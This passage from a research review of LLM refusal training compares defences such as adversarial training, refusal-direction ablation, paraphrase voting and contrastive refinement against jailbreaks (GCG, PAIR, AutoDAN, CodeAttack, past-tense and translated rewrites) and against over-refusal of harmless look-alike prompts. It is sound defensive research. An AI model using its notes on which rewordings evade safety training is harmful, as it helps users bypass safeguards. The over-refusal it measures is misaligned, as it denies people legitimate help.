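| Wrapped | No | 5,750 | 43.6% | 50.7% | 76.0% |
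| Plain | Yes | 2,750 | 47.5% | 45.2% | 52.9% |
| Wrapped | Yes | 5,750 | 63.6% | 55.5% | 69.7% |

Averaged over the five rewritings, combining restated requests with wrapped harmless examples does far better than either alone. Most of that advantage comes from the cipher, where the refusal rate was 15.2% with wrapped harmless examples alone, 57.0% with restated requests and plain harmless examples, and 96.4% with the combination. Without the cipher, adding restated requests to the wrapped examples raised the refusal rate by about 5 points. Wrapping the harmless examples raised it by about 10 points when the model also restated the request, and by 3 when it did not.

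The wrapped harmless examples may therefore matter more for refusing disguised requests, but they did not reduce over-refusal on OR-Bench. Learning to answer a question about air pollution inside a thriller frame teaches a model that the frame is not a reason to refuse, which does not help it with an unwrapped question about poisons. Restating the request, by contrast, was associated with less over-refusal in both comparisons.

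These differences are weak evidence because the versions vary in size as well as content, and each comes from a single training run. Increasing the harmless examples from 3,500 to 4,500 in the full method lowered the five-rewriting average from 63.6% to 48.0%, a bigger change than most of those in the table. It is also unclear whether the harmful targets in the third version kept the restated request, since the description covers only its absence from the harmless targets. If they did keep it, the model could have learned that restating a request leads to a refusal.

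A-GCRT gives a separate test of grouping. With only the variance term, the model refused 51.2% of the rewritten harmful requests and 74.5% of the OR-Bench prompts. With only the term that depends on the label, the rates were 50.6% and 48.7%, and with both terms they were 46.7% and 17.4%. Agreement within a group did not reduce over-refusal until a label also determined which response the group should share. It is harder to explain why adding the variance term to the label term reduced over-refusal so much. Changing the margin from 5 to 2.5, 7.5 or 10 gave OR-Bench rates of 29.3%, 49.4% and 61.3%, so the best result depends on a narrow choice of margin. A second Qwen model, trained on other harmful requests with a margin of 5, reached 19.9%, which makes it less likely that the 17.4% was luck.

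The order of WIFA-Boost's two stages seemed to matter even more, but that result is suspect. With the stages reversed, the model refused 22.2% of the rewritten requests, almost exactly the untrained model's rate, and it also matched the untrained model on HarmBench. Yet the last stage in the reversed order was the same training that raised the refusal rate to 63.6% when used alone. A failed training run or a test of the wrong saved model would explain the result at least as well as the order of the stages.

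### Reasoning about plain requests

If writing out what a request asks for is enough, it should help even when the training data contains no wrappers. Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tested something close to this in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*. They asked GPT-4o to reason step by step about plain harmful requests, following written guidelines, and to rate the safety of its own reasoning before it refused. They then trained Llama base models to produce the reasoning and the refusal without the guidelines in the prompt. They trained comparison models on the same requests with direct refusals, also from GPT-4o. Both training sets contained 5,000 harmful requests and 30,000 helpful examples.

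For the 8-billion-parameter model, reasoning cut the attack success rate from 45.5% to 4.0% on Jailbreak Chat, a collection of role-plays and similar prompts. The rate fell from 50% to 17% on requests rewritten in the past tense, and from 92% to 44% on requests with persuasive arguments. None of these forms appeared in training. Refusals can therefore generalise to new wrappers without training on wrapped examples, grouping prompts or adding a consistency penalty.

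Wang, Qin and colleagues argue that a model has the relevant knowledge after ordinary refusal training, but that the training fails to elicit it. They note that a model trained this way gave at least one safe response to 95% of the Jailbreak Chat prompts when it had 64 attempts at each. This is weak support, because a model that refused only 5% of the time would have about a 96% chance of refusing at least once in 64 attempts. The gains from training on reasoning are better evidence for their claim.

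Training on reasoning alone was not enough, however. In a smaller experiment with 800 harmful requests, a model trained only on step-by-step reasoning still failed on 30.0% of the Jailbreak Chat prompts, barely better than the 31.5% for direct refusals. In one published example, the model's reasoning labelled a request to plan a violent protest as harmful, but the model still answered it. Asking the model to rate its own reasoning reduced failures to 11.0%, and making the final response depend explicitly on that rating reduced them to 4.5%. Aziz and colleagues found the same gap between recognising harm and refusing in low-resource languages.

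WIFA's targets place a refusal straight after a harmful request and an answer after a harmless one, so the model has to infer the reason. *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning* (2025) describes targets in which the model states the user's intent, explains which category of harm it falls under, and then refuses. Training on WIFA's wrapped requests with and without such an explanation, using the same number of examples in each set, would separate the effect of the explanation from that of the harmless examples. The tests would need to include harmless requests that sound dangerous. Wang, Qin and colleagues checked helpfulness only on programming, mathematics and the use of software tools, where a model has little reason to refuse.

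## Perturbing internal representations and voting over paraphrases

AIR, WIFA and activation consistency training (ACT) need several versions of each request, while other methods need only the original. Some of these change the model's internal representation of a harmful request and train the model to refuse it anyway. Semantic smoothing collects responses to several paraphrases of the request and takes a majority vote, without changing the model's weights.

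Training models against changes to their internal representations made them much harder to jailbreak, even with attacks absent from training, though some became less useful or refused more harmless requests. This training doesn't guarantee consistent responses to paraphrases, because a changed representation may not correspond to any real prompt. Voting uses real paraphrases, but it only strengthens the response that most of them already receive.

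### Training against the worst small change

Adversarial training repeats two steps. The first finds the small change δ to a harmful prompt's representation h(x) that most weakens refusal. The second adjusts the model's weights θ so that it refuses despite the change. Define the refusal margin as

m_θ(x, δ) = log p_θ(refusal | h(x) + δ) − log p_θ(harmful response | h(x) + δ)

The margin is positive when the model is more likely to give the refusal than the harmful response. The two steps then form a min-max problem:

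min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −m_θ(x, δ) ]

E is the average over harmful training prompts, and ε is the radius of the ball in which δ must stay.

For a small radius ε, the lowest margin in the ball is roughly m − εg, where m is the unperturbed margin and g is the steepest slope of the margin. If m = 3, g = 40 and ε = 0.1, the lowest margin is −1, so the model is more likely to comply than refuse there. Training can fix this by raising m above 4 or reducing g below 30, but only reducing g makes the model smoother. To avoid blanket refusals, developers also train on harmless prompts with helpful answers or penalise drift from the original model.

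### Shifting embeddings

A language model first converts each token of a prompt into an embedding. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) shifted these embeddings during training, a method they call continuous adversarial training (CAT). An earlier method, R2D2, searched for actual strings of tokens that weakened refusal, which took about 2,570 passes through the model per example, compared with 20 for CAT.

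CAT made models more resistant to attacks that use real text. On Gemma 2B, the success rate of GCG's character strings fell from 70% to 5%. On Mistral 7B, it fell from 87.5% to 17.5%, but PAIR's readable rewrites still succeeded 77.5% of the time, down from 90%. Each test used only 40 requests.

The shifts themselves seem to matter. In CAPO, a variant that uses preference training, fine-tuning Gemma without shifts reduced GCG's success rate by 2.5 percentage points, or one request, while a version with a single-step search for the shift reduced it by 62.5 points.

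The loss of usefulness after CAT varied widely between models. Gemma and Mistral still answered all 40 harmless commands in one test, but Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answered only 65%, down from 97.5%. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) reports a much larger loss in a newer version of Mistral 7B. The average success rate of six attacks fell from 60% to 5%, but a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older reference model only 16% of the time, down from 91%.

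Fu and Wang tried to reduce this drawback by adding a penalty on the model's embedding matrix. Vicuna 7B's preference rate was 65% with their method and 37% with CAT, but Llama 3's was 30% with their method and 46% with CAT. They weighted the safety loss at 0.1 in their method and 0.5 in CAT, which may explain the gain on Vicuna. They acknowledge that changing the strength of the penalty made little difference.

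In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang and Birrell (2026) give more weight to the examples hardest for the model to refuse. They report substantially lower attack success rates with similar compute.

### What the ball contains

Xhonneux and colleagues say they set ε to between 0.05 and 0.1 times the average length of a token embedding, although their table of settings gives 0.3 for two models. These are short distances. If two embeddings have length 1 and the cosine of the angle between them is c, the distance between them is

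√(2 − 2c)

A distance of at most 0.1 requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.995, and a distance of at most 0.3 requires at least 0.955. Different words are unlikely to have embeddings this similar, so the ball around a prompt may contain no other real prompt.

A shifted prompt also has the same number of tokens as the original, so a paraphrase with a different number lies outside the ball, however large ε is. A model could therefore refuse everywhere inside the ball and still comply with the paraphrase.

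However, GCG's prompts also lie outside the ball, because they contain extra tokens, and CAT still made models refuse many of them, so the training must affect more than the ball. Xhonneux and colleagues report a correlation of 0.99 between models' vulnerability to shifted embeddings and their vulnerability to GCG, but the p-value of 0.0075 is what a correlation that strong would produce across only four models.

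Fu and Wang offer a theoretical explanation based on a simplified, linear language model that solves regression problems. They prove that its error under attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1)

where N is the number of examples in the prompt, M is the number the attacker can change, and ρ is the largest change to each. The σᵢ are the singular values of the trained embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions, and σ_min is the smallest.

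A larger ε lowers this limit if the singular values stay the same, but training with a larger ε could change them. A lower limit also doesn't guarantee a lower error. More importantly, the attacker can shift each input, and therefore its embedding, only by a bounded amount. Paraphrasing has no such bound, so the theory doesn't explain why CAT would make responses to paraphrases consistent.

The evidence on real rewordings is mixed. When Xhonneux and colleagues made HarmBench requests more polite, CAT reduced Mistral's attack success rate from 42.5% to 15%, while CAPO raised Gemma's from 5% to 10%. While chatting with their models, they also noticed that adding "Could you please" to a refused command, whether harmful or harmless, could get the model to comply. They attribute this to training data written mostly as commands, which fits the results of Klerings and colleagues on grammatical form.

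Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) report in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* that adversarially trained models are still vulnerable to requests that are translated into another language or rewritten in the past tense. They attribute this to training sets that cover too few of the prompts users might write. To address this, they use another language model to generate more varied prompts and apply continuous adversarial training to those, which they report works substantially better than earlier methods. In Wang and colleagues' circle game, this corresponds to adding more balls rather than enlarging the existing ones.

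### Removing the signal for refusal

In *Robust LLM Safeguarding via Refusal Feature Adversarial Training*, Yu, Do and colleagues (2025) changed a model's hidden activations instead of its token embeddings. An earlier method, latent adversarial training (LAT), also changes hidden activations, searching for the change that makes a harmful response most likely. Yu and colleagues' method, ReFAT, removes a single direction associated with refusal, without a search.

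They calculate that direction from average activations, as Wang, Wang and colleagues did for translated prompts. They found that four kinds of jailbreak, including readable role-plays, moved activations against this direction. When they restored the original value along it, most of the attacks stopped working. So the change used in training resembles what real jailbreaks do. It is less clear whether small shifts in embeddings do too.

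Yu and colleagues also claim that removing this direction approximates the worst possible change. Their test is weak because they compared the direction with only 99 random ones. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, as in Llama 3 8B, the closest of 99 random directions to the worst-case direction would typically have a cosine of only about 0.04 with it. So a direction could be worse than all 99 and still be far from the worst.

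ReFAT trains on 5,000 harmful requests with refusals and 5,000 harmless ones with answers. It also uses 150 harmless prompts from XSTest that resemble harmful ones. During training, it removes the refusal direction from the model's internal representations of some of the harmful requests. None of the training prompts are jailbreaks, so all the attacks in the table are new to the model. AutoDAN evolves jailbreaks by repeatedly varying and selecting them. The last column gives the share of 100 other XSTest prompts that the model answered.

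| Model and training | GCG | PAIR | AutoDAN | Human-written jailbreaks | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, original | 27.1% | 29.9% | 2.1% | 7.1% | 97.2% |
| with refusal training | 28.3% | 29.1% | 1.5% | 7.2% | 96.4% |
| with CAT | 11.8% | 16.1% | 0.8% | 8.0% | 96.6% |
| with LAT | 9.1% | 20.7% | 0.1% | 6.3% | 98.0% |
| with ReFAT | 13.3% | 11.5% | 0.9% | 5.5% | 97.6% |
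| Mistral 7B, original | 63.5% | 69.7% | 77.4% | 72.9% | 92.4% |
| with refusal training | 57.5% | 43.4% | 50.1% | 15.3% | 88.4% |
| with CAT | 19.9% | 45.7% | 32.4% | 10.1% | 83.6% |
| with ReFAT | 16.6% | 21.8% | 28.5% | 6.5% | 88.4% |
| Gemma 7B, original | 61.4% | 38.4% | 13.0% | 26.2% | 89.2% |
| with refusal training | 54.7% | 29.5% | 11.8% | 9.9% | 88.4% |
| with CAT | 14.9% | 14.8% | 9.1% | 9.4% | 87.9% |
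| with ReFAT | 11.6% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 9.9% | 88.7% |

ReFAT's advantage over CAT is clearest against PAIR, the attack most like ordinary rewording. Against human-written jailbreaks, ReFAT did little or no better than plain refusal training on Llama and Gemma. Llama's AutoDAN results mean little, because the original model responded harmfully to 10.4% of the plain requests but only 2.1% of AutoDAN's versions. Other researchers trained the LAT model, so differences in data may affect the comparison with it.

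Over-refusal hardly changed in Llama and Gemma, and in Mistral it rose by the same amount as with ordinary refusal training. This is encouraging, but the models had trained on other prompts from the same test set. A stricter test would use a different kind of harmless prompt that resembles harmful ones.

### Removing the signal at random

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar method called DeepRefusal. It finds one refusal direction before training and keeps it fixed, whereas Yu and colleagues recalculate theirs every four steps. DeepRefusal selects each layer with probability p, then removes the direction at each token in a selected layer, again with probability p. At p = 0.5, the direction is removed at about a quarter of layer-token positions. In some training examples, the response also begins with harmful text, and the model must learn to refuse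 after it.

The table shows how p affected Llama 3 8B. CodeAttack presents a harmful request as a programming task and was not used in training. The over-refusal test contains 200 harmless prompts from XSTest and OR-Bench that resemble harmful ones.

| Training | CodeAttack success | GCG success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training only | 58.8% | 62.0% | 39.5% |
| With harmful openings, p = 0 | 46.7% | 50.0% | 20.0% |
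| p = 0.1 | 14.0% | 34.0% | 22.0% |
| p = 0.3 | 0.8% | 22.0% | 23.5% |
| p = 0.5 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 28.5% |
| p = 0.7 | 0.0% | 2.0% | 40.5% |
| p = 1 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 49.5% |

At p = 0.3, the model refused almost every CodeAttack prompt, with little evidence of more over-refusal than at p = 0. Stopping GCG required p = 0.5, and larger values mainly increased over-refusal. A plausible reason is that removing the refusal direction makes a harmful request's activations more like those of a harmless one. A model trained to refuse such activations may then also refuse harmless requests that naturally produce them.

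Xie, Zhang and colleagues don't report over-refusal rates for the original models, so the full effect of their method on over-refusal is unknown. Their refusal-only baseline also looks unusually weak. It raised GCG's success rate on Llama 3 from 24% to 62%, while refusal training barely changed that rate in Yu and colleagues' experiment.

DeepRefusal's results on unseen attacks varied more across models than the paper's claim of a roughly 95% reduction suggests. CodeAttack's success rate fell from 89.6% to 0% on Gemma 7B, but only from 86.5% to 73.5% on Mistral 7B. Mistral also had the lowest over-refusal rate of the four models trained with DeepRefusal, at 8.5%, against 21.5% to 30.5% for the others. The training may have left Mistral less likely than the others to refuse in general, but one model is too little evidence to tell.

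DeepRefusal's results in other languages are promising. On translated requests, Llama 3's attack success rate fell from 22.3% to 0.2% in French and from 20.2% to 0.5% in Tamil. Across five languages, Mistral's highest rate after training was 5.9%. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful prompts in low-resource languages often produce a weaker harm signal than usual. The results fit that finding, since DeepRefusal trains a model to refuse even when a related signal is missing. But Xie, Zhang and colleagues published no comparison with ordinary refusal training in these languages, and no refusal rates for harmless translations.

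Yu and colleagues found that some GCG prompts still led the ReFAT-trained Llama model to give harmful answers in Italian or slangy English. They suggest calculating the refusal direction from more linguistically varied prompts.

### Voting over paraphrases

Semantic smoothing needs no access to the model's activations. In *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing*, Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024) use a language model to rewrite each prompt several times. The seven types of rewrite include paraphrasing, summarising, translating and correcting the spelling. The protected model responds to every version, and a judge labels each response as a refusal or an answer. The system then returns one response at random from the majority group.

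Suppose the model refuses 80% of the possible rewrites of a harmful prompt, and the system samples five. The probability that at least three receive refusals is

10(0.8³)(0.2²) + 5(0.8⁴)(0.2) + 0.8⁵ ≈ 94%

If the model refuses only 40% of the rewrites, the same calculation gives a refusal rate of about 32%, so voting makes the defence worse. Voting also increases over-refusal for any harmless prompt whose rewrites the model refuses more than half the time. For example, it raises a 60% refusal rate to about 68%.

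The calculation assumes that the five results are independent. This is reasonable for a single prompt if the system samples each rewrite and response separately. But the 80% must then be that prompt's own refusal rate, not an average over many prompts. If the model refuses every rewrite of 80% of harmful prompts and no rewrite of the other 20%, voting still refuses only 80% of the prompts. An attacker can also look for prompts whose rewrites the model never refuses.

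In Ji and colleagues' tests on Vicuna 13B, jailbreaks that PAIR had written for the undefended model succeeded 20% of the time against the best version of their defence, which uses a small network to choose the rewrites. That rose to 34% when PAIR could attack the defended system directly, compared with 76% without the defence. The defence reduced AutoDAN's success rate in direct attacks from 90% to 42%.

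Much of the benefit seems to come from summaries that remove the jailbreak's wrapper, rather than from voting. Direct PAIR attacks on Vicuna succeeded 38% of the time against voting over summaries alone, compared with 64% against voting over paraphrases. They succeeded 70% of the time against a simpler defence that used another model to paraphrase the prompt once, so voting over five or more paraphrases may be little better than using one. Summarising works much like the rewriter in Broomfield and colleagues' guardrail and carries the same risks.

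Rewriting can also introduce a weakness. One of the seven rewrites puts verbs into the past tense, which Hu and colleagues identify as a way to get past adversarially trained models. The network mostly selected this rewrite for harmless prompts, but it could also select it for a harmful prompt that looked harmless enough.

The system impaired ordinary use more for some models than for others. On a test of following precise instructions, Vicuna's score fell from 46.8% to 44.2%, while Llama 2's fell from 44.7% to 31.1%. The main tests of usefulness did not focus on harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, so they provide little evidence about over-refusal. The system also takes more compute, because it must rewrite and answer each prompt several times.

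Ji and colleagues tested voting only on Vicuna, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, so it is unclear how well it would work today. Xie, Zhang and colleagues describe run-time defences as complementary to safety training and leave them out of their comparison, so their results don't show whether DeepRefusal makes voting unnecessary.

### Smoothness across neurons

Yeon, Cinus and colleagues (2025), in *Graph-Regularized Sparse Autoencoders for LLM Safety Steering*, use a penalty that closely resembles those in graph-based learning, but their graph connects neurons, not prompts. A sparse autoencoder expresses a model's activations as a combination of a few directions from a large learned set. Two neurons share an edge if they activate similarly across a collection of prompts. For a direction that gives neuron u the value f_u, the penalty is

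Σ A_uv (f_u/√d_u − f_v/√d_v)²

where A_uv is the weight of the edge between neurons u and v, and d_u is the total weight of u's edges. The penalty makes connected neurons contribute similarly to each direction. It doesn't compare the model's responses to two prompts, however similar they are.

Yeon and colleagues use the resulting directions to steer a model towards refusal when a classifier detects a risk. On JailbreakBench, the graph penalty widened the gap between Llama 3 8B's refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts by 20.1 percentage points, compared with the same system without the penalty. The method may therefore make refusals more selective, but the experiment does not test whether smoothness across prompts helps refusals generalise.

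## Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

A model should help a user kill a Python process, which is an ordinary computing task, but refuse to help kill a person, even though the two requests share most of their wording. Most consistency methods make responses to similar prompts more alike, which is the wrong thing to do with such a pair.

Several kinds of training help models tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Some add harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, and another removes the stock phrase that usually opens a refusal. All substantially reduced over-refusal. Most also made models refuse slightly fewer unseen harmful prompts, and in a few cases the drop was large.

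### XSTest and its contrasts

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) introduced the test set that many later experiments use to measure over-refusal. It has 250 safe questions, 25 for each of ten types of prompt. The types include words with two meanings (such as "coke" in a question about buying a can of it), figures of speech, violent verbs with harmless targets, crimes in video games, definitions, historical events and the private details of fictional characters.

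The other 200 prompts are unsafe contrasts, which Röttger and colleagues wrote by changing the safe questions as little as possible. They show whether a model answers the safe questions because it distinguishes them from unsafe ones or because it answers everything. In 2023, Mistral AI's 7-billion-parameter chat model fully refused only 0.8% of the safe questions, but it also complied with some of the most dangerous contrasts.

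Meta's Llama 2 refused too often, fully refusing 38% of the safe questions and partly refusing another 21.6%. For example, it refused to explain how to kill someone in Call of Duty, even though it identified the question as being about a game. GPT-4 did best, fully refusing 6.4% of the safe questions and refusing all but one of the unsafe contrasts.

Röttger and colleagues attribute the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning that models react too strongly to particular words. That is probably only part of the explanation, because a model's general caution also seems to affect how much a dangerous-sounding word matters. When they removed Meta's default system prompt from Llama 2, full refusals fell from 38% to 14%, although the questions and the model's weights were the same.

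Newer models often have low refusal rates on XSTest. *Safety for Whom?* reports a rate of 2.0% for Qwen3-8B before any further safety training, and 0.8% for a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its larger R1 model. But the DeepSeek model also gave unsafe responses to 58% of harmful prompts on average, so it seems to refuse few requests of any kind. XSTest has been public since 2023, so some models may have trained on it. Over-refusal persists on other tests, as Neuwinger and colleagues' results for GPT-OSS-20B show.

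### How smooth refusals can be

Let r(x) be the probability that a model refuses prompt x, and d(x, x′) the distance between two prompts. A smoothness bound limits how quickly refusal can change:

|r(x) − r(x′)| ≤ K · d(x, x′)

K is the steepest slope the bound allows. Suppose a model should refuse a harmful prompt with a probability of at least 0.9 and its harmless look-alike with a probability of at most 0.1. The two probabilities must differ by at least 0.8, so

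K ≥ 0.8/d

Suppose a harmful prompt and a harmless one are 0.05 apart, and the model's refusal probability can change by at most K per unit of distance. The two refusal probabilities can then differ by 0.8 only if K is at least 16. If K is 10, they can differ by at most 0.5, so a model that refuses the harmful prompt 90% of the time must refuse the harmless one at least 40% of the time. More generally, for prompts a distance d apart, the probability of answering the harmful prompt plus the probability of refusing the harmless one is at least 1 − Kd, however good the training is.

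Loosening the bound to K = 16 removes this conflict but also most of the benefit. Refusal probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound of 16 has no effect on prompts more than 1/16, or 0.0625, apart. Many paraphrases are farther apart than that, so the bound would not make the model treat them alike. Anonto and colleagues, for example, accepted paraphrases with a cosine similarity as low as 0.60, which is a cosine distance of 0.4.

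This argument applies to a uniform bound over all prompts. Consistency training on selected pairs can avoid the problem by giving zero weight to similar prompts with opposite labels, but those pairs must first be identified. Training can also change the distance between prompts. If the model learns to represent two prompts 0.4 apart instead of 0.05, a slope of 2 is enough to separate their responses.

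### Sensitivity and invariance

Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, analysed the same conflict in image classifiers. They distinguish two kinds of error:

- **Excessive sensitivity:** a small change leaves the correct label the same but changes the model's verdict.
- **Excessive invariance:** a small change alters the correct label but leaves the model's verdict the same.

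A model that answers a harmless question but refuses a paraphrase of it is too sensitive to wording. A model can also be too invariant, responding the same way to requests that are worded alike but differ in harm. For example, it might refuse to explain both how to kill a person and how to kill a Python process, or it might explain both.

A model can miss a harmful paraphrase of a request and also refuse a harmless look-alike. Suppose the paraphrase is 0.3 away from the harmful request and the look-alike is 0.05 away. Making the model refuse everything within 0.04 of the request doesn't protect against the paraphrase, and any radius large enough to cover the paraphrase also blocks the look-alike.

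The problem would go away if the distance always placed prompts with the same label closer together than prompts with different labels. Tramèr and colleagues call such a distance "aligned" and prove that constructing one is as hard as solving the classification task. With an aligned distance, one labelled example of each class would be enough to classify any new input, because the input would always be closer to the example with the correct label. Constructing an embedding in which distance is a fully reliable guide to refusal is therefore as hard as working out which requests a model should refuse.

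Tramèr and colleagues experimented with images of handwritten digits. One model was mathematically guaranteed to stay correct on 87% of test images if each pixel changed by no more than 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee assumed that such changes never turn one digit into another, but the researchers made changes within that limit that did, according to human labellers. The model agreed with the labellers on 60% of the images altered by an automated method and on only 12% of those altered by hand, which is close to the 10% expected from random guessing.

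They also found that models trained to resist larger changes disagreed with people more often on these images. This result concerns changes to pixels and may not hold for language models given reworded prompts. But DeepRefusal showed a similar pattern, where removing the refusal direction at more positions during training made attacks less successful and over-refusal more common.

### Why refusals spread to look-alikes

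Ordinary refusal training can cause this problem even without a consistency penalty. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* explains the effect in terms of gradients, the directions in which small changes to a model's weights most increase some quantity. Suppose one training step with learning rate η makes a refusal of prompt x more likely. To a first approximation, the same step changes the log-probability of a refusal for another prompt x′ by

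Δ log p(refusal | x′) ≈ η · g(x′) · g(x)

where g(x) is the gradient of the log-probability of a refusal for x. If the inner product g(x′) · g(x) is large and positive, learning to refuse x also teaches the model to refuse x′.

In a made-up example with only two weights, suppose g is (3, 1) for the question about killing a person and (3, −1) for the one about killing a Python process. The shared 3 might come from the word "kill", and the second number from what is being killed. With η = 0.01, a step on the harmful prompt raises the log-probability of refusal by 0.10 for that prompt and by 0.08 for the harmless one. If the shared part were 1 instead of 3, the inner product would be 1 − 1 = 0, and the step would not change the harmless prompt's log-probability of refusal.

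A real model has many possible next tokens, so *Discern Truth from Falsehood* uses a matrix of these inner products and measures its overall size for the first token of the response. This measure was high between harmful prompts and harmless look-alikes at the start of refusal training and stayed high throughout. The measure ignores signs, so it shows that training on one kind of prompt strongly affects responses to the other, but not in which direction.

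The experiment used base versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B, trained on 20,000 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. As training continued, the models refused more harmful prompts and also more harmless prompts that resembled them. By the end, all three models refused more than 20% of these harmless prompts. In the smallest model, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms also briefly reached about 10%.

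### Pushing look-alikes apart

The proposed remedy, Discernment via Contrastive Refinement (DCR), adds a short training stage before refusal training, using 250 harmless look-alikes and 500 harmful prompts. This stage makes the model's internal states at a middle layer more alike for prompts with the same label and less alike for prompts with opposite labels. A consistency penalty, by contrast, can at best ignore pairs with opposite labels.

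For prompt i, training minimises

log(1 + Σₚ exp(16 · [0.75 − sᵢₚ]₊²) · Σₙ exp(16 · [sᵢₙ − 0.25]₊²))

where s is the cosine similarity between two states, p runs over prompts with the same label as i, and n over prompts with the opposite label. The brackets [·]₊ replace negative values with zero. A harmful and a harmless prompt with a similarity of 0.9 contribute exp(16 × 0.65²) ≈ 860 to the second sum. A pair with a similarity of 0.3 contributes only about 1.04. Training therefore concentrates on the look-alikes that the model finds hardest to tell apart.

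DCR took its 250 harmless look-alike prompts from XSTest, so XSTest is not a fair test of the result. The table instead gives the share of harmless prompts answered on OR-Bench, and the average share across OR-Bench and three other unseen sets. The last column gives the share of 938 harmful prompts that received a safe response.

| Model and training | OR-Bench answered | Four-set average | Safe responses to harmful prompts |
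|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, refusal training | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| with look-alikes added | 69% | 78% | 77% |
| with DCR | 83% | 88% | 81% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, refusal training | 34% | 72% | 95% |
| with look-alikes added | 53% | 78% | 95% |
| with DCR | 71% | 88% | 94% |
| Llama 3 8B, refusal training | 59% | 82% | 93% |
| with look-alikes added | 59% | 82% | 91% |
| with DCR | 85% | 92% | 91% |

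With DCR, safe responses to harmful prompts fell by only 1 percentage point in Qwen2.5-7B and 2 in Llama 3, and rose by 9 in the smallest model. However, the harmful prompts were mostly plain requests, so the results provide little evidence about jailbreaks. DCR also slightly reduced general knowledge, and a judge somewhat preferred the answers that the two larger models gave without it.

The middle row for each model shows that adding the same 250 look-alikes with helpful answers to ordinary training achieved much less. This supports the contrastive method, though 250 examples among more than 21,000 may have been too few to matter. DCR's OR-Bench result for the smallest model is also uncertain, because the paper gives 83% in its main results and 93% elsewhere for what appears to be the same setting.

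The improvement is better supported than the explanation for it. The paper includes a proof that making internal states less similar weakens the link between gradients, but one step treats a lower bound as an upper bound, so the conclusion doesn't follow. The measured link did weaken after DCR, but the harmless prompts used to measure it came from XSTest, which had been used in DCR's training, so it is unclear how far the change extends to new prompts.

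Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration*, propose a different explanation. They found that models attend less to the target noun in harmless requests that resemble harmful ones than in other prompts, so the word that makes the request harmless has less influence. Increasing attention to the noun didn't help, so they compared pairs of prompts that differ only in the noun, identified the attention heads that reacted most strongly to the harmless version, and weakened those heads whenever the model seemed about to refuse.

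With this method, which needs no further training, Qwen2.5-7B answered 87% of the OR-Bench prompts. It responded safely to 92% of harmful prompts, compared with 95% after refusal training alone. Llama 3 8B answered 86% of the OR-Bench prompts, and its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts fell from 93% to 90%. The two explanations may be compatible, since training through shared gradients could have produced those attention heads.

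### Refusal triggers

Researchers can also change the training data so that the harmless examples lie closer to the harmful ones. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* starts with the harmless parts of harmful training prompts. For example, GPT-4o turned a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents into one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. The paper calls these harmless parts refusal triggers, because the model has seen most of their content only alongside a refusal.

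GPT-4o was also used to rewrite each trigger at three levels, to test how far refusals spread. Level 1 changed only the wording. Level 2 could drop one detail, such as the word "legally". Level 3 could drop any number of details, leaving, for example, a general question about obtaining documents from an office safely.

The next table gives refusal rates before and after safety training. The Llama 3 model, whose refusals another developer had disabled, received ordinary SFT. The Llama 2 model received a variant in which each training refusal comes after a few compliant words. For both models, the training loss weighted harmful examples at 0.2 and harmless ones at 0.8.

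| Prompt | Llama 3, before → after | Llama 2, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal trigger | 3.6% → 71.4% | 22.2% → 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2% → 70.6% | 16.6% → 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2% → 64.3% | 14.9% → 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0% → 45.4% | 3.2% → 31.7% |

Over-refusal fell as the prompts became less like the training data. Llama 2 showed part of this decline before training, and the same may have been true in Wang and colleagues' experiment with 47 jailbreaks. But training also increased over-refusal less for level 3 prompts, by about 29 percentage points compared with 45 for the original triggers. Similarity mattered much less when the training included no harmless examples, because Llama 3 then refused nearly everything, including 96% of level 3 prompts.

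The remedy is to train on the triggers, paired with helpful answers. The comparison models were trained on about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca as their harmless examples, while the new method used 248 triggers. Each cell in the table gives the percentage before safety training, after training with Alpaca, and after training with triggers. Koala contains everyday requests, and HEx-PHI contains harmful ones.

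| Model and method | OR-Bench refused | Koala refused | SORRY-Bench attack success | HEx-PHI attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, SFT | 16.8 / 99.9 / 59.2 | 5.0 / 57.2 / 21.1 | 85.7 / 1.4 / 8.0 | 84.6 / 0.0 / 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5, SFT | 10.4 / 99.6 / 51.6 | 3.3 / 43.3 / 15.0 | 90.7 / 0.5 / 4.9 | 87.9 / 0.3 / 3.6 |
| Llama 2, SFT with compliant openings | 4.9 / 99.9 / 55.3 | 7.8 / 33.3 / 12.2 | 47.6 / 18.2 / 25.1 | 62.4 / 3.3 / 5.8 |
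| Llama 3, reinforcement learning | 16.8 / 98.5 / 57.1 | 5.0 / 6.7 / 4.4 | 85.7 / 8.2 / 25.3 | 84.6 / 0.3 / 9.7 |

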